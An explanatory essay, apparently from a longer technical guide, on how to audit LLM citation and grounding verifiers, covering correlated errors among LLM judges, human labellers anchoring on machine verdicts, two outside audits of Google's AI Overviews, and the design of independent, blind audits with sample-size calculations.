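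Choosing judges from different companies hardly lowered the correlation between them. Pairs of judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

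Kohli's examples were harder than most grounding checks. Many were ambiguous even to people, and the judges were wrong on about a third of them. On examples where at least 80% of the people agreed on the label, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent and more accurate judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Each was wrong on about 8% of the pairs, so two judges with independent errors would both be wrong on about 0.6%. Two of these judges were both wrong on around 5%, 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict.

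Some of that correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and their disagreement will look like a shared error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on another 5% of the pairs, the measured correlation would still be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation for a panel of small open-weight models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

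The open-weight models shared few errors with the frontier models, with an average correlation of 0.07, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% from GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Hossain and colleagues also used eight grounding datasets from MiniCheck's benchmark to test whether giving less weight to judges with correlated errors improves a panel's decisions. On samples of about 140 to 150 examples, neither of their two methods beat a simple majority vote.

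A panel can be useful even when its judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes. It still did better than each of its members, unlike Kohli's panel. Adding a new model family also helped more than adding a new prompt, so the benefit of using different developers seems to vary with the task.

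### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Over a million test inputs, the programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

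Several programmers made mistakes on the same inputs without copying from one another, because some inputs were harder to handle correctly. Judges that have nothing in common except the claims they check can also miss the same claims. Suppose 80% of ungrounded claims are easy and each of two judges misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each judge misses 42%. Each judge then misses 10% overall. Even if the judges' misses are unrelated within each group, both judges miss 3.6% of the claims, a correlation of 0.28 between their misses.

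Difficulty is probably only part of the reason language models make the same errors, since they also learn from much of the same text. Kohli controlled for how much people disagreed about each example, which accounted for only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an ideal one with unrelated errors. But an example that is easy for people may still be hard for models, so this test could miss some of the effect of difficulty.

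### Auditing one company's model with another's

A developer who already has a production check mainly needs to know how many of its false passes a second judge will catch. Verifier A from the earlier example passes 20 of 100 ungrounded claims. Suppose the developer audits the released claims with a judge from another company that also misses 20% of ungrounded claims overall. The judge catches 16 of the 20 if the two models' misses are unrelated, but only 8 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5.

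Knowing the judge's miss rate on ordinary claims doesn't fix this. An evaluator who has measured that rate at 20% will assume that the 8 catches are 80% of the total and estimate that 10 ungrounded claims got past A, when the real number is 20. A has already removed most of the claims that this judge is good at catching, and the judge misses 60% of the ungrounded claims that remain. The evaluator would need to measure the judge's miss rate on claims that A has passed.

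## Human judges who did or did not see the machine's verdict

An evaluator needs reference labels, usually from people, to measure how many ungrounded claims a second judge misses. If those people can see a verifier's verdict when they label, their labels may repeat its mistakes. The organisers of the TREC 2024 RAG track, where UMBRELA graded the passages, had people label citations both with and without seeing a machine's verdict.

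### The TREC support study

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST-trained assessors on answers from 45 submitted systems to 36 queries. For each sentence of an answer, GPT-4o and an assessor graded only the first passage the sentence cited. "Full support" meant that the passage backed everything in the sentence, "partial support" some of it, and "no support" none of it. GPT-4o's prompt suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence, much as in Rashkin and colleagues' test.

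On 22 topics, the assessors graded from scratch. On the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's grade and could keep it or change it.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Sentences graded | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o gave the same grade | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o gave the higher grade | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4o gave the lower grade | 13% | 8% |

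(Kappa and the last two rows follow from the paper's published counts.)

A production check needs only a pass or a fail. If only full support counts as a pass, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on 74% of the sentences they graded from scratch and 82% of those they graded by editing its verdicts. Measured against the from-scratch labels, GPT-4o has a false-pass rate of about 27% and a false-flag rate of about 26%. Against the edited labels, the rates are 21% and 14%. A developer who had only the edited labels would therefore report a much better verifier, although the model and its prompt were the same.

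### Did the verdict help people or sway them?

Seeing GPT-4o's grade may have helped the assessors judge support correctly. Without it, they made careless mistakes. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives those ages, but an assessor marked the sentence as having no support. An assessor who sees a grade of "full support" might look again and find the line.

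Seeing the grade may also have led assessors to repeat GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes graded a sentence as partially supported when it shared only a theme with the passage. An assessor hesitating between "partial" and "none" could easily accept that grade.

Agreement would rise in both cases. No topic appeared in both conditions and scores varied a lot between topics, so agreement could also have risen because the 14 edited topics were easier.

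Sentences that GPT-4o graded "partial" and the assessor graded "none" made up 15.1% of the from-scratch set and 8.5% of the edited set. Sentences that GPT-4o graded "full" and the assessor graded "none" made up 5.9% and 6.3%. So assessors still overruled GPT-4o on the clearest conflicts, and nearly all of the change came from differences of one grade. GPT-4o's suggestion could help or mislead assessors in those closer cases.

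To separate the explanations, an evaluator would give both groups of assessors the same sentences and decide at random who sees the verdict. The evaluator would also need careful labels from people who never saw the verdict. If GPT-4o is right about 80 of 100 sentences and its grades only help, agreement with it should rise on those 80 and not on the other 20. If agreement also rises on the 20, people are adopting its mistakes. The evaluator could also show different people opposite grades for the same sentence and see whether they follow the grade they were shown.

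*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that used the same texts in every condition, though on a more subjective task. Crowdworkers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided its themes. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw Llama's suggestions.

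Easier texts can't explain those increases. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because people can reasonably disagree about a quote's themes. A grounding check leaves less room for interpretation, so suggestions may have less effect there. Workers were also slower with GPT-4's suggestions, taking between 66 and 79 seconds per quote instead of 54, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

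People who know a subject well may defer less to a machine's verdict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts, most of them computer scientists, saw an LLM judge's reasons and reconsidered cases where they had disagreed with it about whether part of a report was relevant. They adopted the judge's answer significantly more often when the question was only close to their field than when they had written the question themselves. In both situations, they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, but they more often accepted both answers as defensible when the question was their own.

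Hiding the verdict makes sense in an audit of released claims, because every released claim has the same verdict. Verifier A, in the earlier example, accepted all 875 claims it released, of which 855 were grounded and 20 were not, so its verdict can't help an auditor tell them apart. But if seeing the verdict leads the auditor to overlook half of the ungrounded claims, the measured share of grounded claims will be 98.9% instead of the true 97.7%. A verifier that also points to the supporting sentence could be more useful, though it might point to the wrong one.

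*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their authors, offers a compromise for other labelling work. Annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment. An expert then reviewed a set of cases focused on disagreements. In several of them, the model had detected something the annotators had missed, and the researchers still had the original labels for comparison.

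### Judging the disagreements again

To check which was right when GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, Thakur and colleagues also sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person grade them from scratch. On the topics first graded from scratch, this independent judge gave the same grade as GPT-4o 51% of the time, the same grade as the NIST assessor 31% of the time, and the third grade 18% of the time. On the edited topics, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time.

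A disagreement with a person doesn't prove that the verifier is wrong. A second look showed that some assessors had clearly missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, as with Joe Jonas's age. Occasionally they had marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that those assessors were relying on what they already knew, as a model can when it accepts the claim that George Harrison was born in Liverpool.

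The paper goes further and suggests that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task, but the recheck is weaker evidence for that. Only one person did it, and that person was more generous than the assessors, rating 50% of the disputed sentences fully supported when the assessors had rated 47% unsupported. GPT-4o was also more generous than the assessors, so a lenient reader would tend to agree with it whether or not it was right. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o, but it used the same prompt and had the same tendency to choose "partial support".

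The recheck also left out every sentence on which GPT-4o and the assessor had agreed. They could both have been wrong about some of those, for instance by missing an unsupported detail at the end of a long sentence, which was one of GPT-4o's common errors. If the organisers had replaced the disputed labels with the independent judge's, GPT-4o's agreement on the from-scratch topics would have risen from 56% to about 78%. The recheck could not have lowered this figure, because it covered only labels that differed from GPT-4o's.

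These figures also put a rough upper limit on how often the two people agreed. Even if the independent judge had confirmed every grade that GPT-4o and the assessor shared, the two people would have agreed on only about 70% of the from-scratch sentences. Even then, a verifier that always agreed with one of them would be scored wrong on about 30% of those sentences under the other's labels.

### Doctors and other experts

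Experts also disagree about citations. SourceCheckup, a system built at Stanford, checks whether the sources a chatbot cites support its medical statements. In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), SourceCheckup's developers report that physicians reviewed hundreds of statements with their sources. GPT-4 then did the same task and agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

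GPT-4 could agree with the doctors' consensus more often than two doctors agree with each other without being better than a doctor. Suppose three doctors each judge 90% of statements correctly and their errors are unrelated. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, but their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agrees with the majority on 88% of statements. It seems to beat the doctors by six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns against misreading its own results this way. A fairer test would compare the model and one doctor with the consensus of the other doctors.

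SourceCheckup then judged more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. It found that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support in any source the model provided. One answer gave a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, while the source discussed only biphasic ones, which use lower currents. These models are old, and GPT-4 was judging GPT-4's answers, so the exact figure matters less now than how the developers validated the judge.

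More recent studies have found anything from close agreement to very little. *Verifiable by Construction* had two annotators grade 70 clinical claims with quotations. They agreed with each other on 91% of the claims, and with the LLM judge on 91% and 89%. Whenever an annotator and the judge disagreed, the judge was stricter, whereas GPT-4o tended to be more lenient at TREC. Both annotators confirmed all 30 claims that the judge had marked as fully supported, but with so small a sample, up to about one in ten of the judge's acceptances could still be wrong.

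*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) had five medical experts check five claims against 50 abstracts each. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improving the task. The experts had to decide which abstracts were relevant as well as what they showed, which is harder than reading one cited passage.

A judge's measured accuracy can also depend on whose labels it is compared with. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, so the researchers let each label further claims alone. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement. On the other annotator's claims, it missed one of the 46 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected at most five of the 55 supported ones. The annotators mostly labeled different claims, which may explain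 some of the contrast.

### Reporting how uncertain the labels are

A human label is the best reference available for most grounding checks, but it is still one reader's judgment. Suppose a careful reader wrongly rejects about 26 of A's 855 grounded claims (3%) and misses 4 of its 20 ungrounded ones (20%). The reader will reject about 42 claims in total, so A will seem to have released about twice as many ungrounded claims as it did.

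A high rate of agreement between readers can hide this problem. If two readers each reject 15 of A's 875 released claims, but none of the same ones, they still agree on 97% of the claims. Kappa corrects for that, but it can be confusing by itself. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed on 92.6% of labels, yet kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". An auditor should publish the counts behind both figures, including how many claims both readers rejected and how many only one did.

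Agreement rates should also be reported with the rule for counting ties. When Hwang and colleagues' experts compared reports, one expert sometimes called a tie where another had a preference. Agreement was 55% if those cases counted as disagreements and 83% if they earned half credit.

Agreement between people is also less informative if they all saw the same machine verdict. In the COVID-19 experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they hadn't seen its suggestions, but 38% when the software highlighted them. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.69 between physicians who worked separately on medical reasoning, but both physicians in each pair had started from the same labels proposed by the system, so part of their agreement may come from those labels.

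*MedPRMBench* calculates its interval for kappa, 0.669 to 0.713, by repeatedly drawing whole cases at random and recalculating kappa. The same method suits grounded answers, because claims in one answer often rely on the same passages and may all be wrong together. Drawing single claims instead of whole answers would usually make the interval too narrow.

Such an interval accounts for chance in which answers the auditor sampled, but not for mistakes in the labels. For those, the auditor can calculate the score twice, counting the disputed claims first as grounded and then as ungrounded. With the two readers who each rejected a different set of 15 claims, A's score would lie between 96.6% and 100%. A third reader could narrow that range by judging the 30 disputed claims without seeing the earlier labels. That reader should also judge some claims that both readers accepted, since both may have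 missed the same errors.

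## Two outside audits of Google's AI Overviews

Two outside groups audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026: the start-up Oumi, at the request of the New York Times, and three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. A Gemini model writes the Overviews, and neither group used a Google model to check their grounding, so neither audit was a re-run or a self-check. In their best-known results, Oumi judged 56% of answers to be incompletely supported, and the university team judged 11% of claims to be unsupported.

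### Oumi's audit

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview if one appeared, and converted the image to text. GPT-5 compared the answer with SimpleQA's reference answer. HallOumi++, an unreleased version of Oumi's verifier HallOumi, then checked each sentence against the cited text. Oumi ran this procedure in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February, after the switch to Gemini 3.

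According to the New York Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

GPT-5 checked only the fact the question asked for, while HallOumi++ checked the whole Overview. An Overview that gives the right opening date for a museum but adds an unsupported detail about the building therefore counts as correct and ungrounded, even though a reader could still confirm the date from the links.

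Webb's figures differ a little from the newspaper's. The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers to the 158 questions for which Oumi obtained usable Overviews and citations in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 158 questions. In the larger February set of 1,609 answers, 842 of the 1,472 correct ones (57%) had at least one unsupported claim.

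Webb suggests that newer models built to reason may hallucinate more. Longer answers could also explain the rise. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported, independently of one another. Then 36% of answers with two claims contain at least one unsupported claim, and 59% of answers with four claims do. If Gemini 3 wrote more, the rate could have risen this much with no change in the share of claims that are unsupported. Webb gives the number of claims only for February (4,876, or about three per answer), so we can't tell whether answers got longer.

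HallOumi++ also had little text to check against, because Oumi gave it only the passages that the citations in AI Overviews linked to, not the whole pages. A claim that the next paragraph supports would therefore count as unsupported. Most citations link to a particular passage, and Oumi dropped every answer with a citation that didn't lead to a passage it could find, because it wanted to use only the text that Google claimed as its source. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the same pages. The newspaper therefore overstated the result when it said that the linked websites didn't completely support the answers, since Oumi had checked only passages from them.

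### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". Google complained that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

Wrong reference answers would distort the accuracy figure. If Google's answer is right and SimpleQA's is wrong, GPT-5 marks Google's answer as an error. Only 9% of answers fail, so even a few such cases matter. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a fact-checked version that Google built from about a quarter of the questions, but three points is still large relative to a 9% error rate.

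The grounding result hardly depends on the reference answers, because HallOumi++ didn't use them. Among all 1,609 answers, right and wrong, between 52% and 61% contained an unsupported claim. (Webb doesn't report how many of the wrong answers had full support, hence the range.)

The complaint about unrealistic questions is stronger. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong and designed the test for models without internet access. The error rate Oumi measured may therefore be well above the rate for ordinary searches.

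The New York Times article nevertheless applies SimpleQA's 9% error rate to all of Google's searches, more than five trillion a year, and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, so the estimate also assumes that every search produces an Overview. In the university study, 13.7% of searches did, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million an hour at the same error rate.

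The complaint applies less to the comparison between October and February, since Oumi asked the same questions both times. Neither complaint is about HallOumi++ or the short passages it received, which matter more for the 56% figure.

### The university study

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used real searches. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches that Google Trends listed as popular in 19 categories, then ran each one in a fresh browser with no history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 Overviews. Trending searches aren't typical of all searches, and just over half of those in the study were about sport.

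For each Overview, software downloaded the full text of the cited pages, except those on social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, then split the Overview into claims that each state one fact. With a separate prompt, the same model compared those claims with all the cited pages and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
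|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages state it directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages contradict one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | The pages contradict it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | The pages don't mention it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Omission was the most common failure. For example, one Overview stated that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Contradictions could be subtle. Another Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the source, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering lunar orbit.

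The "vague" label is lenient. The example in Grok's prompt pairs the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system with a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". Xu and colleagues would count that claim as supported, but it fails Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. If every vague claim were counted as unsupported, the unsupported rate would be 15.4%.

The missing pages have the opposite effect. Social media and video sites supplied 14% of the citations. If a claim came from a YouTube video, Grok would probably have labelled it as omitted. About 60% of the omitted and incorrect claims were in Overviews that cited at least one social media or video site. Xu and colleagues calculate that if those sites supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%.

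Some pages had also changed by the time the software saved them. In the climate category, where most searches were about the weather, Grok found support for only 48% of claims. Xu and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that changed in the hours or days after Google wrote the Overview.

The Overviews change too. When the same search produced an Overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of links was identical in 0.24%. For others to be able to check the verdicts, an auditor therefore has to save the answer and its sources at the same time.

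### Why 56% and 11% are not rival estimates

Oumi's 56% is a share of answers, and the university's 11% is a share of claims. A single unsupported claim is enough to make an answer ungrounded, so a low rate for claims can produce a high rate for answers. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported and an answer contains seven independent claims, the chance that at least one is unsupported is

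$$1 - 0.89^7 \approx 0.56$$

This is only an illustration. It matches Oumi's figure because it assumes seven claims per answer, and neither study's answers averaged seven. Real claims also aren't independent. The Overviews in the university study had about 13 claims each, so 78% of the Overviews would be ungrounded if claims were independent. The actual figure was 58%, because the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the answers. In 64 Overviews, Grok found no supported claims.

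Both studies published enough to compare them on the same units.

| | Oumi, February | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches |
| Answers checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per answer | About 3 | About 13 |
| Text supplied to the verifier | Cited passages | Full cited pages, without social media |
| Verifier | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
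| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 52–61% | 58% |

The failure rates for whole answers are nearly the same, but Oumi's failure rate for individual claims is three times the university's. The agreement on whole answers is probably a coincidence. Oumi's answers had far fewer claims, which offset the higher failure rate per claim.

Part of the threefold gap may come from what each study counts as a claim. Webb describes HallOumi++ as checking sentences, while Grok checked single facts. If a sentence contains four facts and each has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the sentence fails 37% of the time. The same thing happens in Google Cloud's *Titanic* example, where a whole sentence lost its citation because one actor was wrong.

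The difference in questions probably contributes to the gap too, because a trending news story appears on many pages and an obscure fact may appear on very few. After Xu and colleagues removed searches about fast-changing information, the unsupported rate still ranged from 5% in health to 14% in shopping. Oumi's shorter passages and the other study's generous "vague" label would also widen the gap. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. A simple first test would be to give Grok only the cited passages, or to give HallOumi++ the full pages.

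### How well the auditors tested their verifiers

Because the auditors were independent of Google, there is less reason to suspect them of wanting a flattering result. That doesn't make their verifiers accurate. (Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it had an interest in showing that its verifier could find problems.)

Oumi has published little evidence of HallOumi++'s accuracy. A person checked its output on 25 correct Overviews and found 0% false positives and about 3% false negatives. Webb doesn't explain whether a "positive" is a supported claim or an unsupported one. If it means an unsupported claim, HallOumi++ didn't wrongly flag any grounded claims. At three claims per answer, 25 Overviews contain about 50 grounded claims, and finding no false flags among 50 is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to about 6%. A 6% rate would fail 17% of fully grounded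 three-claim answers. The person presumably saw HallOumi++'s verdicts while checking them, which may have influenced the result.

In Xu and colleagues' audit, two annotators first reviewed how Grok had split 100 Overviews into claims. Only 24 of its 1,379 claims were faulty, but it had left out 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody knows how many of those facts had support. Including them could raise the share of Overviews with an unsupported claim above 58%, but could not lower it.

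The annotators then relabelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.94), and after they resolved their disagreements, their labels matched Grok's on 98 of the 100. Grok's labels were too favourable for one clear claim and one vague one, and it made no mistakes on the 60 claims it counted as unsupported.

The 98% gives only limited support to the 11% estimate, because most of that estimate depends on just 20 of those verdicts. The 20 verdicts were on clear claims, which make up 85% of the total. One was wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the mislabelled claim was unsupported or only vaguely supported. If it was unsupported and 5% of all clear claims were like it, the overall unsupported rate would be about 15% instead of 11%.

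The paper also doesn't explain what the annotators read when they checked omitted claims. They judged each claim against the "same matched references", meaning the pages that Grok had identified as relevant, but Grok's instructions were to list no pages for an omitted claim. If the annotators read only the pages Grok had listed, they couldn't have found any support that it had overlooked.

This check also could not have caught the problems with missing and outdated pages. For example, a person who reads a weather page saved a day late will agree with Grok that it doesn't support the previous day's forecast.

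A larger human-checked sample of the claims that Grok accepted would have helped most. If people had compared 300 of them with the full pages, without seeing Grok's verdicts, and found 5% unsupported, the margin of error would have been about 2.5 points either way. Xu and colleagues could then have corrected the 11% for unsupported claims that Grok had accepted.

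## How to build an independent audit

Oumi and the Washington University team both kept Google's models out of their audits, but their results still depended on which text the verifier saw and how software divided the answers into claims. An independent audit therefore has to choose the text and divide the answers independently of the system it checks, as well as use a different model.

### What an audit can share with the production check

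| Shared part | What the audit may then miss |
|---|---|
| Model | Claims that the model misreads the same way each time |
| Prompt | Claims that pass because the instructions are loose or leave out a rule |
| Claim splitter | Claims, or parts of claims, that the splitter dropped |
| Retrieved evidence | Contradictions and conditions elsewhere in the source |
| Sample | Grounded claims that the check deleted |
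| Labels | Mistakes that readers copied from the verifier, or that the verifier learned from the same labels |
| People who gain from a good score | Errors that a convenient rule or sample leaves out |

Replacing one of these parts leaves the others in place. In the clinical study *Verifiable by Construction*, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the guideline sections that 14 models answered from, picked out the sentences that made clinical claims, and judged whether the quotations supported them. It was also one of the 14 models. The researchers repeated the judging with GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.3 and saw no sign that DeepSeek favoured itself.

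But all three judges assessed only the claims that DeepSeek had picked. DeepSeek kept 568 of GPT-5 Mini's 574 sentences and only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792. Many of the Haiku exclusions may be right, because Haiku often wrote its quoted evidence into the answer itself, which left little to check once software had removed the citations. However, the judges could not have noticed any wrong exclusions, and the researchers say they can't rule out an effect from the earlier stages.

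The evidence a judge sees may matter more than which model does the judging. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that, on seven public benchmarks, changing only what a judge saw made more difference than switching among three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. An auditor may therefore gain more by giving a cheap model the whole page than by giving a more expensive model the snippets that the production check used.

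A developer who chooses the counting rules after seeing the results can get a better score without falsifying anything. In the university audit of AI Overviews, the unsupported rate was 11.0% or 15.4% depending on how the researchers counted vague claims. The auditor should write the rules down before labelling starts, and should be someone whose bonus or sales don't depend on the score.

### Dietz's four conditions

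Dietz gives four conditions under which an LLM judge produces reliable scores:

1. The judge is independent of the system, with no shared model family, prompts or training signals.
2. The judge answers small questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
3. The evaluation uses material that an LLM can't guess, such as nuggets written by people.
4. People judge current systems again in every round of evaluation.

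Grounding checks already mostly meet the condition that questions be small, because software splits answers into claims. The condition that the material be unguessable is harder to meet. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends nuggets that human experts define, but in the Crucible experiments, keeping nuggets secret did not protect the citation score. In a grounding check, the auditor can keep only three things secret: the choice of claims to test, the human labels on those claims, and the errors the auditor planted.

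*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* treats a judge's score as valid only for one round, one set of human judgments and one class of systems verified to be independent of the judge, because developers can later add the judge to their systems. To verify independence, the auditor has to ask the developer which models and prompts the system contains.

Dietz drew the conditions from earlier experiments and did not test them together. A judge from another model family would meet the independence condition as worded, but judges from different companies still make many of the same errors, so the auditor also has to measure that overlap.

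### Blind evaluation at TREC

TREC now has a track for testing LLM judges blind, described in *TREC Auto-Judge* by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues. Research groups submit answers from their search and report-writing systems to other TREC tracks. The Auto-Judge organisers remove the names and pass the answers to teams that have built judges. Those teams submit their grades before NIST's assessors finish theirs, and the organisers then compare the two sets of grades.

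The order matters because nobody can adjust a judge, or train its model, to match labels that don't exist yet. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) adds further protections. The organisers delay publishing the human results, and teams can submit their judge as a program that the organisers can run again on new answers. The organisers can also alter the documents a judge reads, to test whether misleading text causes wrong judgments. According to TREC Auto-Judge, teams in the 2026 round have until 14 October to submit, and the human assessments will come after the conference.

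The pilot showed that circularity can return through the reference labels. For citation support in RAGTIME, the reference scores came from AutoARGUE, which uses Llama 3.3. Farzi and colleagues tested a judge that ran AutoARGUE's own citation prompt on Llama 3.1. Its ranking of systems had a tau of 0.47 with the reference, meaning the two ordered about 27% of system pairs differently. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the different Llama version and a different way of adding up verdicts. Whatever the cause, the comparison can't show how well the judge agrees with people, because the reference scores came from a model.

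A company can copy the blind procedure with a spreadsheet. One person removes the system names and the production verdicts, gives each claim a random number and keeps the key. That person also collects the outside verifier's verdicts before anyone labels a claim, and nobody changes those verdicts afterwards.

### Choosing and labelling the claims

The auditor should sample whole answers and have people mark the claims in them, because a list from the production splitter would leave out any claims the splitter missed.

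The sample also needs to include rejected claims, because an audit of released claims alone would never find grounded claims that the verifier deleted by mistake. Of the 1,000 drafted claims in the earlier example, verifier A rejected 125, of which 45 were grounded. Verifier B rejected 75, of which 45 were grounded, so 60% of its deletions were mistakes.

For each claim, the auditor needs the full document as it stood when the system answered. The readers can then record separately whether the cited passage supports the claim and whether the document as a whole does. These answers can differ a lot. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, but the figure rose to 85.1% when DeepSeek searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence. DeepSeek searched only when a claim already had partial support, so its search could raise the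 figure but not lower it. The lower figure measures how often the quotation alone is enough for a busy doctor, and the higher one is closer to a measure of grounding.

Kumar and colleagues found that about a tenth of the source gave the judge almost all the benefit of the full text. This doesn't justify using snippets, because an auditor doesn't know in advance which tenth it will be. If the production check's snippet left out an important condition, an audit with the same snippet will miss it too.

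Readers should see the claim and the document, but not the verdict, the system's name or whether the claim was released, because seeing the verdict can bias their labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, so the judge's measured accuracy may be too high. The two annotators in *Verifiable by Construction* did not see the verdicts, but both were authors of the paper.

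### How many claims to label

The simplest audit uses only these human labels. To estimate a share $u$ to within a margin $e$ with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,u(1-u)}{e^2}$$

claims, if they are independent. B's released claims are 7.6% ungrounded, and estimating that to within 2 points takes about 675 claims. For A, where the share is 2.3%, a margin of 2 points would be nearly as large as the share itself. A margin of 1 point takes about 860 claims.

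But claims from the same answer aren't independent. If each answer has $m$ claims and the correlation between their errors is $r$, the auditor needs $1 + (m-1)r$ times as many claims as independent sampling would require. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8 times as many, or about 1,215 claims from 243 answers. The correlation differs between systems, so the auditor should measure it in a small pilot.

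Checking even 675 claims at three minutes each takes one reader about 34 hours, and having a second reader check them too doubles the total. Most developers will want software to do some of the work.

### Checks that need no model

An ordinary program can look up quotations in the source, and *Verifiable by Construction* accepts three kinds of match. An exact match agrees character for character. A normalised match may differ in capital letters, spacing, punctuation style or reference marks. An elided match may leave out the middle of a passage, as long as at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the original order.

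A genuine quotation may still leave out part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation included the recommendation and the dose, but not the 12 weeks.

Elided matching can also accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. Suppose a guideline reads "Aspirin is recommended for patients who have had a stroke. It is not recommended for healthy adults over 70." The quotation "Aspirin is recommended for … adults over 70" would pass, because both fragments appear in the right order. An auditor should send every elided quotation to a person for review.

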